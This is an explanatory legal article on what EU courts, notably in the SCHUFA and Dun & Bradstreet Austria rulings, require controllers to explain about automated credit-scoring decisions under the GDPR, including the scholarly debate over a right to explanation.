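# What European courts say an explanation of an automated decision must contain, and whether interpretability methods can supply it

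## Which decisions and which rules are at issue?

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract worth 10 euros a month to a woman whom the courts call CK. An automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had rated her as not creditworthy enough to pay for it. She asked for the reasons, and the dispute over the answer reached the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, which ruled on it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

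CK could ask because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes an important decision about them. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, does not define that phrase. Lawyers were arguing over it before the law took effect, and national courts have since sent questions about it to the Court of Justice. The two most important rulings are *SCHUFA* (2023), on when a credit score counts as such a decision, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on what the person may then learn. The rulings also matter to computer scientists, because even their developers struggle to explain some decision-making models.

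### From data to score to refusal

A credit check like CK's produces a score, a number that estimates how a person will behave, usually the probability that she will pay what she owes. A statistical model calculates the score from features, which are inputs such as the number of past payment defaults. In CK's case, an expert appointed by the Vienna court listed date of birth, address and sex among the data behind the score, though none of these records whether she pays her bills.

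To build such a model, a company takes the records of many past customers whose payment history it knows and fits a weight to each feature, so that the model's output comes as close as possible to what those customers did. It then applies the same weights to new people. Take an invented model with three features: past defaults, years at the current address, and monthly income in thousands of euros. It combines them as

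z = 1 − 1.5 × defaults + 0.2 × years + 0.5 × income

and turns z into a probability of repayment with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. An applicant with one default, two years at her address and an income of 2,000 euros gets z = 0.9 and a score of 0.71. Without the default she would get z = 2.4 and a score of 0.92. Real models can have far more features, and in some of them the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so that no single weight describes it.

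Whether a lender accepts an applicant depends on her score and on the lender's cut-off, the lowest score it will accept. A lender with a cut-off of 0.80 would refuse this applicant, while one with a cut-off of 0.70 would accept her. Often one company calculates the score and another sets the cut-off. Dun & Bradstreet scored CK and the phone operator refused her, so it is not obvious which of them made the decision. The outcome of *SCHUFA* depended on a question of that kind.

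Under the GDPR, the data subject is the person whose personal data is processed, here CK. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it owes the data subject the information. A scoring company and a lender that buys its scores can each be a controller for their own part of the processing. Scoring a person is a form of profiling, which the GDPR defines as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict her reliability or economic situation.

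### What the GDPR gives the data subject

An automated decision, in the GDPR's sense, is one that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects on the data subject or "similarly significantly affects" her. Article 22(1) gives her the right not to be subject to such a decision. A music recommendation does not qualify because its effects are too minor. A loan refusal does not qualify if a loan officer has weighed the file and used the score as one consideration among several. The GDPR's own examples of decisions that qualify are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment software that rejects people with no human involved.

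Under Article 22(2), the right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and a controller, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The wording "right not to be subject" could mean that controllers are banned from making such decisions or only that people may object to them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission takes the stricter view, telling the public in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that automated processing of this kind is lawful only in those three situations.

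When the controller relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it to provide safeguards. At a minimum, the data subject must be able to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

The duty to inform people about automated decisions comes from three provisions outside Article 22. Article 13(2)(f) applies when the controller collects data from the person herself, and Article 14(2)(g) when it gets them from another source, as credit agencies commonly do. Both require the controller to inform her without being asked. Article 15(1)(h), on which CK relied, lets her request the information at any time, including after a refusal. All three require the controller to disclose whether automated decision-making exists, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and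 the significance and "envisaged consequences" of the processing for her. The controller must do this "at least" for automated decisions in the sense of Article 22, a wording that leaves room for other cases.

Article 12(1) requires whatever the controller tells the data subject under these provisions to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and in clear and plain language. Complete information that does not meet these requirements therefore does not comply.

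EU laws open with numbered recitals, which give the reasons for the articles that follow and help courts interpret them but do not create duties by themselves. Recital 71 of the GDPR repeats the safeguards of Article 22(3) and adds specific information for the person affected and a right to "an explanation of the decision reached" after the assessment. No article of the GDPR expressly grants a right to an "explanation".

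These provisions may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes as amending the GDPR and several other digital laws to cut companies' compliance costs. The Commission also wanted to change Article 22, but an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will now negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 2026). The existing text applies until those negotiations produce a new law.

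### How a question reaches the Court of Justice

National courts and regulators enforce the GDPR. If a national court needs to know what an EU rule means to decide a case, it can pause the case and put questions to the Court of Justice. A court whose judgments cannot be appealed generally must do so. This is the preliminary reference procedure, set out in Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Court of Justice interprets the rule, and the national court decides the case.

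CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the logic of its assessment. The company went to court and argued that a trade secret excused it from saying more. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that the company had infringed Article 15(1)(h), because it had neither given CK meaningful information nor properly justified withholding it. The judgment became final. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to do so because it considered that the company had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing new since the judgment.

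CK sued again, this time in the Administrative Court of Vienna. That court had to determine exactly what Dun & Bradstreet must hand over, which depended on what "meaningful information" covers. In February 2022 it stayed the proceedings and referred six questions to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice held the case back until it had decided *SCHUFA* in December 2023, then asked the Vienna court whether that ruling had settled the matter. The Vienna court replied that it had not, and the Court of Justice answered the questions in February 2025.

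Such an answer binds the court that asked. Other courts in the EU must also follow it when they apply the same provision, though any of them may refer a new question. The interpretation normally applies from the day the provision took effect, because the Court of Justice is stating what the rule has always meant. A case about a 10-euro phone contract in Vienna can therefore determine what a German bank must tell a loan applicant.

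The national court establishes the facts, applies national law and decides the outcome. In CK's case, the Vienna judges had seen signs that Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a favourable score while a different assessment counted against her. The Court of Justice explained what would follow if that were so, but left the Vienna court to establish whether it was and to decide on costs.

### The 2017 dispute over whether the right exists

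Scholars disagreed about these provisions well before a case on them reached the EU Court of Justice. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation", and the press took up the phrase. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the GDPR contains no right to have an individual decision explained.

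Wachter and colleagues' argument depends on two distinctions. An explanation can cover how a system functions (the types of data it uses, its general logic and its purpose) or a specific decision (why this person got this score, from which data and with which weights). It can also come before or after the decision. Beforehand, a controller can describe only the system. Goodman and Flaxman's readers expected an explanation of a specific decision after the fact, and Wachter and colleagues looked for one in three places.

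They found no right to an explanation among the safeguards of Article 22(3). It appears only in recital 71, and they pointed to case law under which a recital can help interpret a rule but cannot itself be one. They also thought the omission was deliberate. During the negotiations, the European Parliament had proposed putting a right to an explanation in the binding article, but the Council preferred to put it in a recital, and the final text did the same.

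They then turned to the duties to notify in Articles 13 and 14, which arise when the controller obtains the data. They argued that the controller can explain only the system at that point.

Article 15 is a harder case for Wachter and colleagues, because a person can invoke it after a refusal. Their paper argues that Article 15 shares its wording with Articles 13 and 14, and that "envisaged consequences" are consequences still to come. It also relies on the GDPR's predecessor, the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which already granted access to the "logic involved". French and British law under the Directive required controllers to name the factors in a decision but not their exact weights. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the credit agency SCHUFA could keep its formula, weights and comparison groups secret. That judgment supports the paper less than it appears to, because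 the court held that a human had made the actual decision and so never ruled on how much of the "logic" a controller must disclose when the decision is automated. An Austrian decision from 2007 suggested instead that the logic could include the criteria and their weights, subject to trade secrets.

Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR grants a more modest "right to be informed" about how a system works in general. They allowed that courts might one day derive a right to an explanation from the right to contest a decision, because the right to contest means little to someone who cannot tell how the controller reached the decision. They called it plausible but unlikely that a court would find a right to an explanation in Article 15.

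Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, replied that the GDPR already contained the right. Articles 13 to 15 require meaningful information about the logic of a decision, which in their view is a right to an explanation, whatever it is called. The Directive had required only "knowledge" of the logic, and they objected that Wachter and colleagues had never analysed the new word "meaningful". They proposed to interpret the word by the information's purpose. The information must make sense to the data subject, who is presumably not an engineer, and must at least let her exercise her rights, for example by helping her tell whether she has grounds for a discrimination claim. They gave the drafting history little weight because negotiators reject proposals for many reasons, and may have left explanation out of Article 22 because Articles 12 to 15 covered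 it.

They also criticised the two distinctions. A trained model is generally deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. Anyone with the full model and the applicant's data can work out her result, so a complete explanation of the system already explains each decision. The distinction based on timing also fails, because a controller can run the data through the model and explain the result before issuing a decision. Selbst and Powles chose the word "generally" deliberately, allowing that systems with randomised outputs might come into use.

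Selbst and Powles are right about determinism, but their point assumes that the applicant has the whole model, and neither side thought the GDPR obliged a controller to hand that over. If she has only part of it, explaining the system is again different from explaining her decision. The lender with the 0.80 cut-off could truthfully tell its applicant that its system looks at defaults, address and income, and she still could not tell whether the default or her income had led to the refusal. Selbst and Powles also had a reply to this: such a list is hardly an explanation, because she can do so little with it. That reply depends on their reading of "meaningful" rather than on determinism.

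The European data protection authorities published draft guidelines in October 2017, while Selbst and Powles's article was in press. According to the draft, people can challenge a decision only if they fully understand how the controller made it and on what basis. A few pages later, the draft treated Article 15 as a broader kind of oversight that did not entitle anyone to an explanation of a particular decision.

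## When does a score count as a decision that must be explained?

The 2017 dispute was about how much a controller must explain, but an applicant refused credit must first find a firm that owes her an explanation. The GDPR clearly requires one only for an automated decision, and a credit agency can argue that it calculates scores and leaves the decisions to others.

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, gave that reply to a woman whom the courts call OQ. The Court of Justice first ruled on Article 22 in her case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023), which lawyers usually call *SCHUFA*.

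### The refused loan

A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA scores a person by assigning them to a group of people with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as that group did.

OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. According to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), the company told her that her score was 85.96%, which sounds like a good chance of repayment, and outlined its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the elements of the calculation and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets, so OQ could not tell what had counted against her. SCHUFA added that it only passed information to its customers, and that they made the decisions.

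In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which doubted SCHUFA's defence because it thought the score normally determines whether a lender contracts with someone and on what terms. In October 2021 the court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score is already an automated decision if the firm that receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

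SCHUFA tried to have the reference thrown out. It argued that it had told OQ enough and had already erased the score, and that a court could check only whether the commissioner had handled the complaint properly. The Court of Justice replied that national courts review the commissioner's decisions on complaints in full, and went on to consider the question referred.

### How the Court read the three conditions

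The Court of Justice considered the three conditions of Article 22(1) in order: whether there was a decision, whether automated processing alone had produced it, and whether its effects were legal or similarly significant.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court inferred from Article 22(1) that the word extends beyond acts with legal force, since the article also covers acts that affect a person in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 supported a broad reading because it allows a decision to "include a measure". The Court concluded that the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness can count as a decision.

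The Court dealt with automation in one paragraph, because SCHUFA's scoring is profiling and the question from Wiesbaden already described the score as the product of an automated process. The Court therefore considered whether the calculation of the score was automated, not whether the bank's refusal was, so it did not matter for this condition whether a person at the bank had handled the file.

The Court considered the bank's behaviour under the last condition, the effect on the applicant. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is insufficient, so the Court held that the score itself affects the applicant significantly. Calculating a score is an automated decision by the agency when the score plays "a determining role in the granting of credit".

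Genicot finds this order curious. He writes that the parties did not dispute that refusing credit is serious enough for Article 22, but did dispute whether the agency or the bank had made the decision. The Court settled that dispute under the heading of effects, relying on how banks behave. The order matters because an agency's legal position now depends on how its customers use its scores.

### The gap in protection

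The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal could count as a decision, OQ could not demand the logic behind the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have taken an automated decision. She could ask the bank, but a bank generally does not have the information. The Wiesbaden court had made this argument, and so had Advocate General Priit Pikamäe, who gave an independent opinion on the case before the judges ruled. SCHUFA would also have escaped the safeguards that Article 22 attaches to automated decisions, although its score largely settled the outcome.

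The bank cannot supply the missing explanation. In the invented example, it knows the applicant's score of 0.71 and its own cut-off of 0.80, but only the agency knows that her one default lowered the score from 0.92.

So the agency must explain its score, which in CK's case means Dun & Bradstreet rather than the phone operator. The lender may still have duties of its own, because the Court accepted that a lender's refusal might also be an automated decision. The Court noted only that the lender could not explain the score. A lender whose computer rejects everyone below 0.80 would presumably have to explain that step, including the cut-off, which the agency may not know. The applicant might then need explanations from both firms to understand one refusal.

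The Court noted that the agency therefore takes on the information duties in Articles 13 to 15. These duties apply to any decision that meets the conditions of Article 22(1), whether or not the decision is lawful. The question of how detailed the explanation must be first came before the Court in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

### What the ruling did to German scoring law

The Court read the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. This settled whether Article 22 bans such decisions or only lets people object to them. A credit agency such as SCHUFA therefore has to meet one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2), as well as the duty to explain, if its scores count as decisions.

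The Wiesbaden court was looking for authorisation by law, and the only German candidate was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. Section 31 lets firms use a score to decide about a contract only under certain conditions. The data must be demonstrably relevant under a scientifically recognised statistical method and must not consist of addresses alone. If the firm uses address data, it must notify the person beforehand. The section also restricts which unpaid debts may count, for example by requiring two written reminders for some. The court doubted that this was enough, because section 31 regulates the use of a score and does not mention its calculation, which is what SCHUFA does.

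The Court of Justice did not decide whether section 31 is valid. It said that if the provision turned out to be incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would have no legal basis and would automatically be in breach of the ban. It also set limits on any national law of this kind:

- The law must contain safeguards, including sound statistical procedures, measures against errors and discrimination, and at least the same rights as Article 22(3).
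- The processing must also satisfy the GDPR's general principles and have one of its ordinary legal grounds, such as consent or a legitimate interest.
- Where the ground is a legitimate interest, the law may not fix in advance how the firm's interests weigh against the person's.

The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether section 31 authorises automated decisions at all and, if so, whether it meets these requirements. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* gives a longer list of tasks, including whether the score had in fact played a determining role in the refusal of OQ's loan, and suggests that the German court might relax some duties on grounds of technical feasibility or trade secrecy. The judgment offers little support for either point. The Court of Justice treated the score's role as already found by the Wiesbaden court, and it described the rights to human intervention,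 comment and challenge as a minimum.

The Court also did not examine the other two exceptions. Genicot notes that SCHUFA has no contract with the people it scores. An agency could still rely on the contract exception by arguing that its score is necessary for the lender's contract, because Article 22(2)(a) refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller", and the lender is one. The agency would then have to show that the lender could not manage without the score.

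### How strong must the reliance be?

The Court gave no threshold. Its formal answer uses the Wiesbaden court's phrase "draws strongly", while its reasoning refers to "a determining role" and to refusal "in almost all cases". These descriptions do not always fit the same lender. Suppose one lender refuses 97 of every 100 applicants whose score is below its cut-off, and another refuses 60 after looking at payslips and existing debts. The first lender matches the facts in *SCHUFA*. The second may well draw strongly on the score, but the score does not determine the outcome, and the Court did not say which description prevails. German and Austrian courts have since had to apply the test to particular lenders and agencies.

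The Wiesbaden finding also covered only low scores. A bank may accept an applicant's score and still refuse her because her income is too low. In that case the score did not cause the refusal, so the agency probably did not make the decision.

Genicot's *Verfassungsblog* article welcomes the ruling but raises a practical objection. The same score can count as a decision or only as information, depending on how the bank that buys it uses it. Yet Articles 13 and 14 require the agency to inform people before it knows how its customers, who may include landlords, employers and insurers as well as banks, will use the score. As one solution, he suggests treating every score from a credit agency as a decision. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose a consumer's score and the key factors that lowered it for a reasonable fee, however others use the score.

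The American comparison supports a general duty to disclose, but Article 22 also bans the decisions it covers unless an exception applies. If every score were a decision, an agency would need an exception even for scores that lenders barely look at, and the Court's requirement of a significant effect would serve no purpose. The objection is also weaker for requests under Article 15. OQ made hers after the refusal, when it was possible to find out how the lender had used her score. For the earlier notices, an agency can avoid the problem by describing its logic to everyone, which the GDPR allows.

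### Does a nominal reviewer help?

Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, reports that companies had generally believed they could avoid Article 22 by having a person take the last step. She also writes that a bank employee made the final decision to refuse OQ, a detail missing from the judgment. That detail would not change the result, because the Court examined only whether the score itself was automated.

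A landlord might buy scores from an agency and have an assistant sign every rejection. If the assistant rejects almost everyone with a low score, the score still plays a determining role, and the agency still owes the explanation.

Human involvement might help the landlord, whose rejection falls under Article 22 only if it is based solely on automated processing. The Court did not say how much a person must contribute for a decision to no longer be solely automated. Its concern that Article 22 could be circumvented is a reason not to accept a signature alone, but it raised that concern about agencies, not landlords. In disputes between drivers and the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, Dutch courts have looked more closely at what human reviewers do.

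A bank that calculates its own scores is a harder case. The gap that worried the Court does not arise, because one firm holds the weights, the score and the cut-off. An applicant could still argue that the internal score is itself a decision, because the Court's reading of "decision" does not depend on who calculates the score. Adding a loan officer who always follows the score would not change that. The bank could reply that the Court tied its warning about circumvention to situations with "three stakeholders" and mentioned only credit agencies and third parties in its formal answer. The applicant's argument fits the purpose of Article 22 better, since a person scored in-house faces the same risks, but the Court did not decide the question in *SCHUFA*.

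In all these cases a court must find out whether the human reviewer influences the decision. The obvious evidence is how often reviewers depart from the score, as in the Wiesbaden finding, but that rate alone can mislead. A careful loan officer who reads every file and agrees with the score 97 times in 100 can have the same record as one who usually signs without reading. To tell them apart, a court would need to know what information each officer had besides the score, how long she spent on each file and whether she had the authority to overrule the result.

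### When several firms hold parts of the file

In *SCHUFA*, one agency had the reasons and one lender did not. The arrangement was less orderly in two decisions that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, adopted on 7 October 2026. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, published a summary of both on 10 November, according to Kerry Thornhill in Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* (2026).

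The applicant worked for Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company, whose post offices offer "BancoPosta" loans. She applied for one through a staff portal, and Deutsche Bank, the lender, refused her. In her complaint of January 2024, she said the bank had entered her net income and existing financial commitments in a platform visible to Poste's loan staff and to anyone using one post office director's workstation. According to the complaint, as quoted in *Italy fines Poste Italiane €48,000 over BancoPosta loan privacy notice* (Rijo, 2026), the application form had no space for her salary because Poste supplied the figure to the bank directly. She also said the bank's privacy notice had promised to send Poste only the outcome of its check with CRIF, which runs an Italian credit information system, and none of the data behind it.

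She first complained only about Deutsche Bank. After a preliminary review suggested that Poste, her employer, was also involved, the Garante's office had to ask her whether she wanted to include it.

Poste and Deutsche Bank had each appointed the other in writing as a processor, the GDPR's term for a firm that handles data on a controller's behalf. The Garante found that each was in fact a controller, because it used the data for its own purposes. The notice given to loan applicants should have told them that their data went to Deutsche Bank. Poste defended its short notice by citing "privacy fatigue", the idea that people stop reading long notices, but the Garante rejected this defence. It fined Poste 48,000 euros and Deutsche Bank 33,000 euros, according to imgpress' *Prestiti BancoPosta sanzione di 48mila euro a Poste Italiane* (2026).

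The Garante did not find that any decision in the case was automated, and neither of its decisions discusses Article 15 or Article 22. They are relevant here because they record who had the reasons. According to the bank, the applicant learns only the final outcome, from Poste, while the analysis of her creditworthiness stays between the two companies. The bank can explain a refusal to Poste in a free-text field so that Poste can pass the explanation on. The companies also told the Garante about "pre-scoring" codes and a score based on how customers use their Poste accounts.

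Thornhill points out that if the refusal *is* automated and the notice names only the intermediary, the applicant will send her request to a firm that did not make the decision. *SCHUFA* makes it even harder to tell whom to ask. If the bank drew strongly on a score from Poste, Poste might owe the explanation of that score, and if it drew strongly on one from a credit information system, the operator of that system might. To choose between them, the applicant would need to know how the bank weighed its sources, which is part of what she is trying to find out.

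## What did the Court of Justice say the explanation must contain?

In October 2019 CK won an order giving Dun & Bradstreet two weeks to explain the logic of its assessment or properly justify why it could not, but she still had only the company's earlier answer. In that answer, the company said it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" and showed her a score indicating very good credit standing, although the phone operator had refused her.

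The Administrative Court of Vienna said in its order for reference (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022) that the city could not refuse to enforce the judgment on the ground that the company had told her enough, because an enforcing authority must carry out a final judgment whether or not it agrees. The court therefore had to draw up the enforcement order itself. Under Austrian law, such an order must leave no doubt about what the company has to do, and a penalty falls due every day until the company does it. "Meaningful information about the logic involved" is too vague for such an order, so the court appointed a university professor to work out what the company would have to hand over.

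The expert's minimum, as the Court of Justice summarised it in paragraph 24 of its judgment, had four items:

- the personal data from which the company formed each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company gave CK for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

The last two items show what was wrong with the "equal weighting" answer. The company turned each fact about a person into a number before combining the numbers. Suppose an agency gives a customer 8 points for her age, 1 for her address and 6 for her sex, and averages them to get 5. If it tells her only that the three factors count equally, she cannot know that her address lowered her score, because the factors differ only in their points. If it also disclosed the intervals, she would learn, for example, that everyone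 aged 35 to 44 gets 8 points, and could check that the agency had put her in the right group. The expert also wanted the company to disclose the neighbouring intervals and their values, from which she could see how slightly different data would affect her score.

He also wanted CK to receive a list of other people's scores, calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The list had to contain at least 25 comparable cases, according to Advocate General Richard de la Tour, who advised the Court of Justice on the case. She could use it to test whether the disclosed rule really produced the company's scores. The Vienna court thought such a check necessary because otherwise any controller could send false information.

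### How the Court read "meaningful information"

The Vienna court asked whether CK should receive seven specific kinds of information. The Court of Justice turned this into the more general question of whether Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person to an "exhaustive explanation" of the procedure and principles the controller actually applied to her data.

The Court began with the word "meaningful", which differs in sense across the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese texts use words for "useful", the Romanian text uses a word for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish words stress importance. The English "meaningful" and the German *aussagekräftig* can mean either that a person can easily understand the information or that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary (paragraphs 40 and 41), so the information must be both useful to the person and understandable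 to her.

The Court read "logic" in the same way. The Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles", and these two words are central to the ruling. The Court concluded that the provision covers "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles by which a controller uses personal data to reach a result automatically (paragraph 43).

On its own, that would come close to the expert's list. But the Court also considered the context, above all Article 12(1), which requires everything the controller tells the person to be concise and intelligible (paragraphs 48 to 50). So the controller must give all the relevant information in a form that a person without technical training can understand.

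Which information is relevant depends on the purpose of the right. For automated decisions, the Court said, the main purpose is to let the person use her rights under Article 22(3) to comment on the decision and contest it (paragraph 55), which she cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it (paragraph 56). In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court said the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

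The Court then concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives the person "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced in her case (paragraph 57). Scholars had been divided on this question in 2017, and Wachter and colleagues had thought that outcome unlikely. The Court used recital 71 to interpret an article that was already binding, not as the source of the right. It interpreted "meaningful" by what the information lets a person do, as Selbst and Powles had in an article that Richard de la Tour cited.

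Wachter and colleagues had argued from the shared wording of Articles 13 to 15 that a request for access under Article 15 gives a person no more specific information than the general notices do. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, responds with an earlier judgment about Austria's postal service, in which the Court held that Article 15, unlike Articles 13 and 14, gives a genuine right of access. He argues that the person can therefore demand more specific information, because otherwise the request would add nothing to the notice. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the Court said that the duties under the three articles form a whole (paragraph 46), which seems to support Wachter and colleagues, but it also included the result of the person's own decision in what the controller must explain (paragraph 57).

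### Seven requirements

The rest of the reasoning sets out what the explanation must achieve. Put together, the Court's requirements are these:

1. The controller must explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied to the person's data to obtain the result (paragraphs 58, 61 and 66).
2. The person must be able to understand which of her personal data the controller used (paragraph 61).
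3. The explanation must cover the result in her case as well as the working of the mechanism, so that she knows the reasons before she comments on the decision or contests it (paragraphs 55 to 57).
4. The controller must give the relevant information in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form (paragraphs 58 and 66).
5. A complex formula on its own is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step (paragraph 59).
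6. The complexity of the processing does not release the controller from its duty to explain (paragraph 61).
7. If the controller told the person one result and used another, it must explain how it obtained the one it used (paragraph 65).

Only requirements 1 and 4 appear in the formal answer in paragraph 66, which omits the word "exhaustive" used in the question. The Court set out the others in its reasoning, but it put them in mandatory terms, and national courts read a formal answer together with the reasoning.

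Requirement 5 concerns what is not enough, but the Court did not forbid a controller to disclose its formula. It quoted guidelines that the European data protection authorities finalised in February 2018, under which the controller should find simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria and need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm (paragraph 60). The word "necessarily" leaves room for a court to find part of a formula relevant in a particular case.

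Requirement 7 arises because CK was refused despite a good score. The Court considered two possible explanations. If Dun & Bradstreet had never shown CK the profile it prepared for the phone operator, she could demand it, because data that a controller generates about a person are also her personal data (paragraph 64). If that profile differed from the good score, the company also had to explain the difference, and so how it had arrived at the "actual" profile (paragraph 65).

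This also shows what the words "actually applied" in requirement 1 mean in practice. The controller has to explain the calculation that counted against the person, and cannot substitute a simpler one that it ran to give her an explanation. A short, clear account of the equally weighted score would not have satisfied the Court if the operator had acted on a score that the company calculated in some other way.

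### What the Court left unanswered

The Vienna court's seven items, listed in paragraph 33 of the judgment, did not all receive an answer.

| What the Vienna court asked about | What the Court of Justice said |
| --- | --- |
| (a) How the company processed the person's data, in enough detail for her to check compliance with the GDPR | Requirement 1 covers the procedure. The Court did not say how much detail such a check needs. |
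| (b) The input data | She may learn which data the company used (requirement 2) and obtain the data themselves under the opening words of Article 15(1) (paragraph 63). |
| (c) The parameters and input variables | Requirement 2 covers her personal data. The Court did not rule on other parameters. |
| (d) The influence of each on the rating | No express duty. In paragraph 62 the Court described one way of conveying it. |
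| (e) Where the parameters came from | No answer. |
| (f) Why she received this rating, and what it implies | Requirement 3 covers the reasons. The Court treated the consequences of the processing as outside the questions (paragraph 45). |
| (g) The categories of profile, and what each one means | No answer. |

The Court did not require all four of the expert's items either. CK can learn which data the company used, but she is not automatically entitled to the formula. The Court did not mention the value of each factor or the intervals. CK could still argue that the number an agency assigns to her address is itself data that it generated about her, and that she may see it for the same reason she may see her profile.

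Item (e) matters more than its place in the list suggests, because an agency could satisfy most of the seven requirements by explaining that a customer's address lowered her score, without telling her why it thinks people at her address pay their bills less reliably. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski 2026) argues that a consumer needs this kind of justification, the facts and rules that make the outcome defensible, more than she needs an account of the computation. Górski points out that judges publish their reasons and nobody asks them to describe the thought process behind a judgment. The Court's phrase "the reasons which led to that decision" (paragraph 56) could support his reading, but everything the Court then required concerns how the controller used the data.

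So the Vienna court still had to write an unambiguous enforcement order from seven general requirements. Richard de la Tour had doubted that the Court, whose task is to interpret EU law, could be as specific as the Vienna judges wished.

### Where the Advocate General went further

Richard de la Tour delivered his Opinion on 12 September 2024. It did not bind the Court, but the judges drew a good deal from it, including its treatment of the language versions and the "genuine right to an explanation". They cited several of its points by number, but not the passages in which he asked the most of the controller.

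In one of those passages, he argues that the controller should describe the method, the criteria "and their weighting", so that the person understands how the controller took each piece of information into account (point 76). Advocate General Pikamäe had similarly proposed in *SCHUFA* that the controller give the reasons for the individual result, together with the factors and their weight "on an aggregate level" (across all cases). In Górski's terms, Pikamäe wanted both a local explanation, of one case, and a global one, of the model in general. The only weights the judgment mentions are the equal ones in Dun & Bradstreet's answer to CK. A national court could still decide that weights are relevant information under paragraph 43, but it cannot cite the Court as having said so. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post by consumer lawyers, concluded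 that consumers still have no direct right to know how an agency weighs their data.

In the other passage, on proof, Richard de la Tour thought that the information must let the person verify that it is accurate and that there is "an objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result (point 71). The Vienna court had asked almost the same question, whether CK must be able to establish that the company had really based its decision on what it told her. The Court of Justice answered the narrower question of whether she can check her own personal data, and said she can under the opening words of Article 15(1) (paragraph 63).

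A false explanation would still breach requirement 1, since it would not describe what the controller actually applied. But the Court did not state a right to the means of checking whether an explanation is true, apart from the procedure for secrets, in which the controller hands the disputed information to an authority or court. This was a serious gap for CK, because she had always complained that the company's answer did not fit the facts.

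The Advocate General was more restrictive than the Court on technical detail. He concluded that a controller need not disclose information too complex for a lay person, such as algorithms. He added that a controller may disclose an algorithm voluntarily if it also explains it (point 77). He also suggested that anonymised examples of similar cases could help the person understand her own (point 78), but the Court did not take up this idea.

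### Is it enough to say what would have changed the result?

The Court did not prescribe weights, so controllers looked to paragraph 62 for practical guidance. There the Court said that in a profiling case like CK's, the national court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is now usually called a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not use the term.

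Commentators disagree about how to read the Court's sentence on counterfactuals. Langenbucher and Bauer (2025), in *Explaining credit scores*, treat it as the Court's solution to the problem and quote the Court as holding that such information "will be transparent enough", which presents a permission as a rule. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, more cautiously says the information "may be sufficient" for profiling, and advises firms that score people's credit to have it ready. Hirsch (2025), in *Das Bonitätsprüfungsunternehmen muss seinen Algorithmus nicht offenlegen, aber erläutern*, reads the sentence as giving the controller a good option. Radtke calls counterfactuals an adequate way to explain an opaque system. He ties the Court's remark to the unusual facts of CK's case, but thinks the method may suit other cases.

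*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, by contrast, lists the effect of changes in the data among what a controller *must* explain. Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), warned the trade association for credit agencies in a circular that a general description of their method would probably not be enough and that the answer must concern the individual case. It added that information under paragraph 62 of the judgment "could also" be given in this context.

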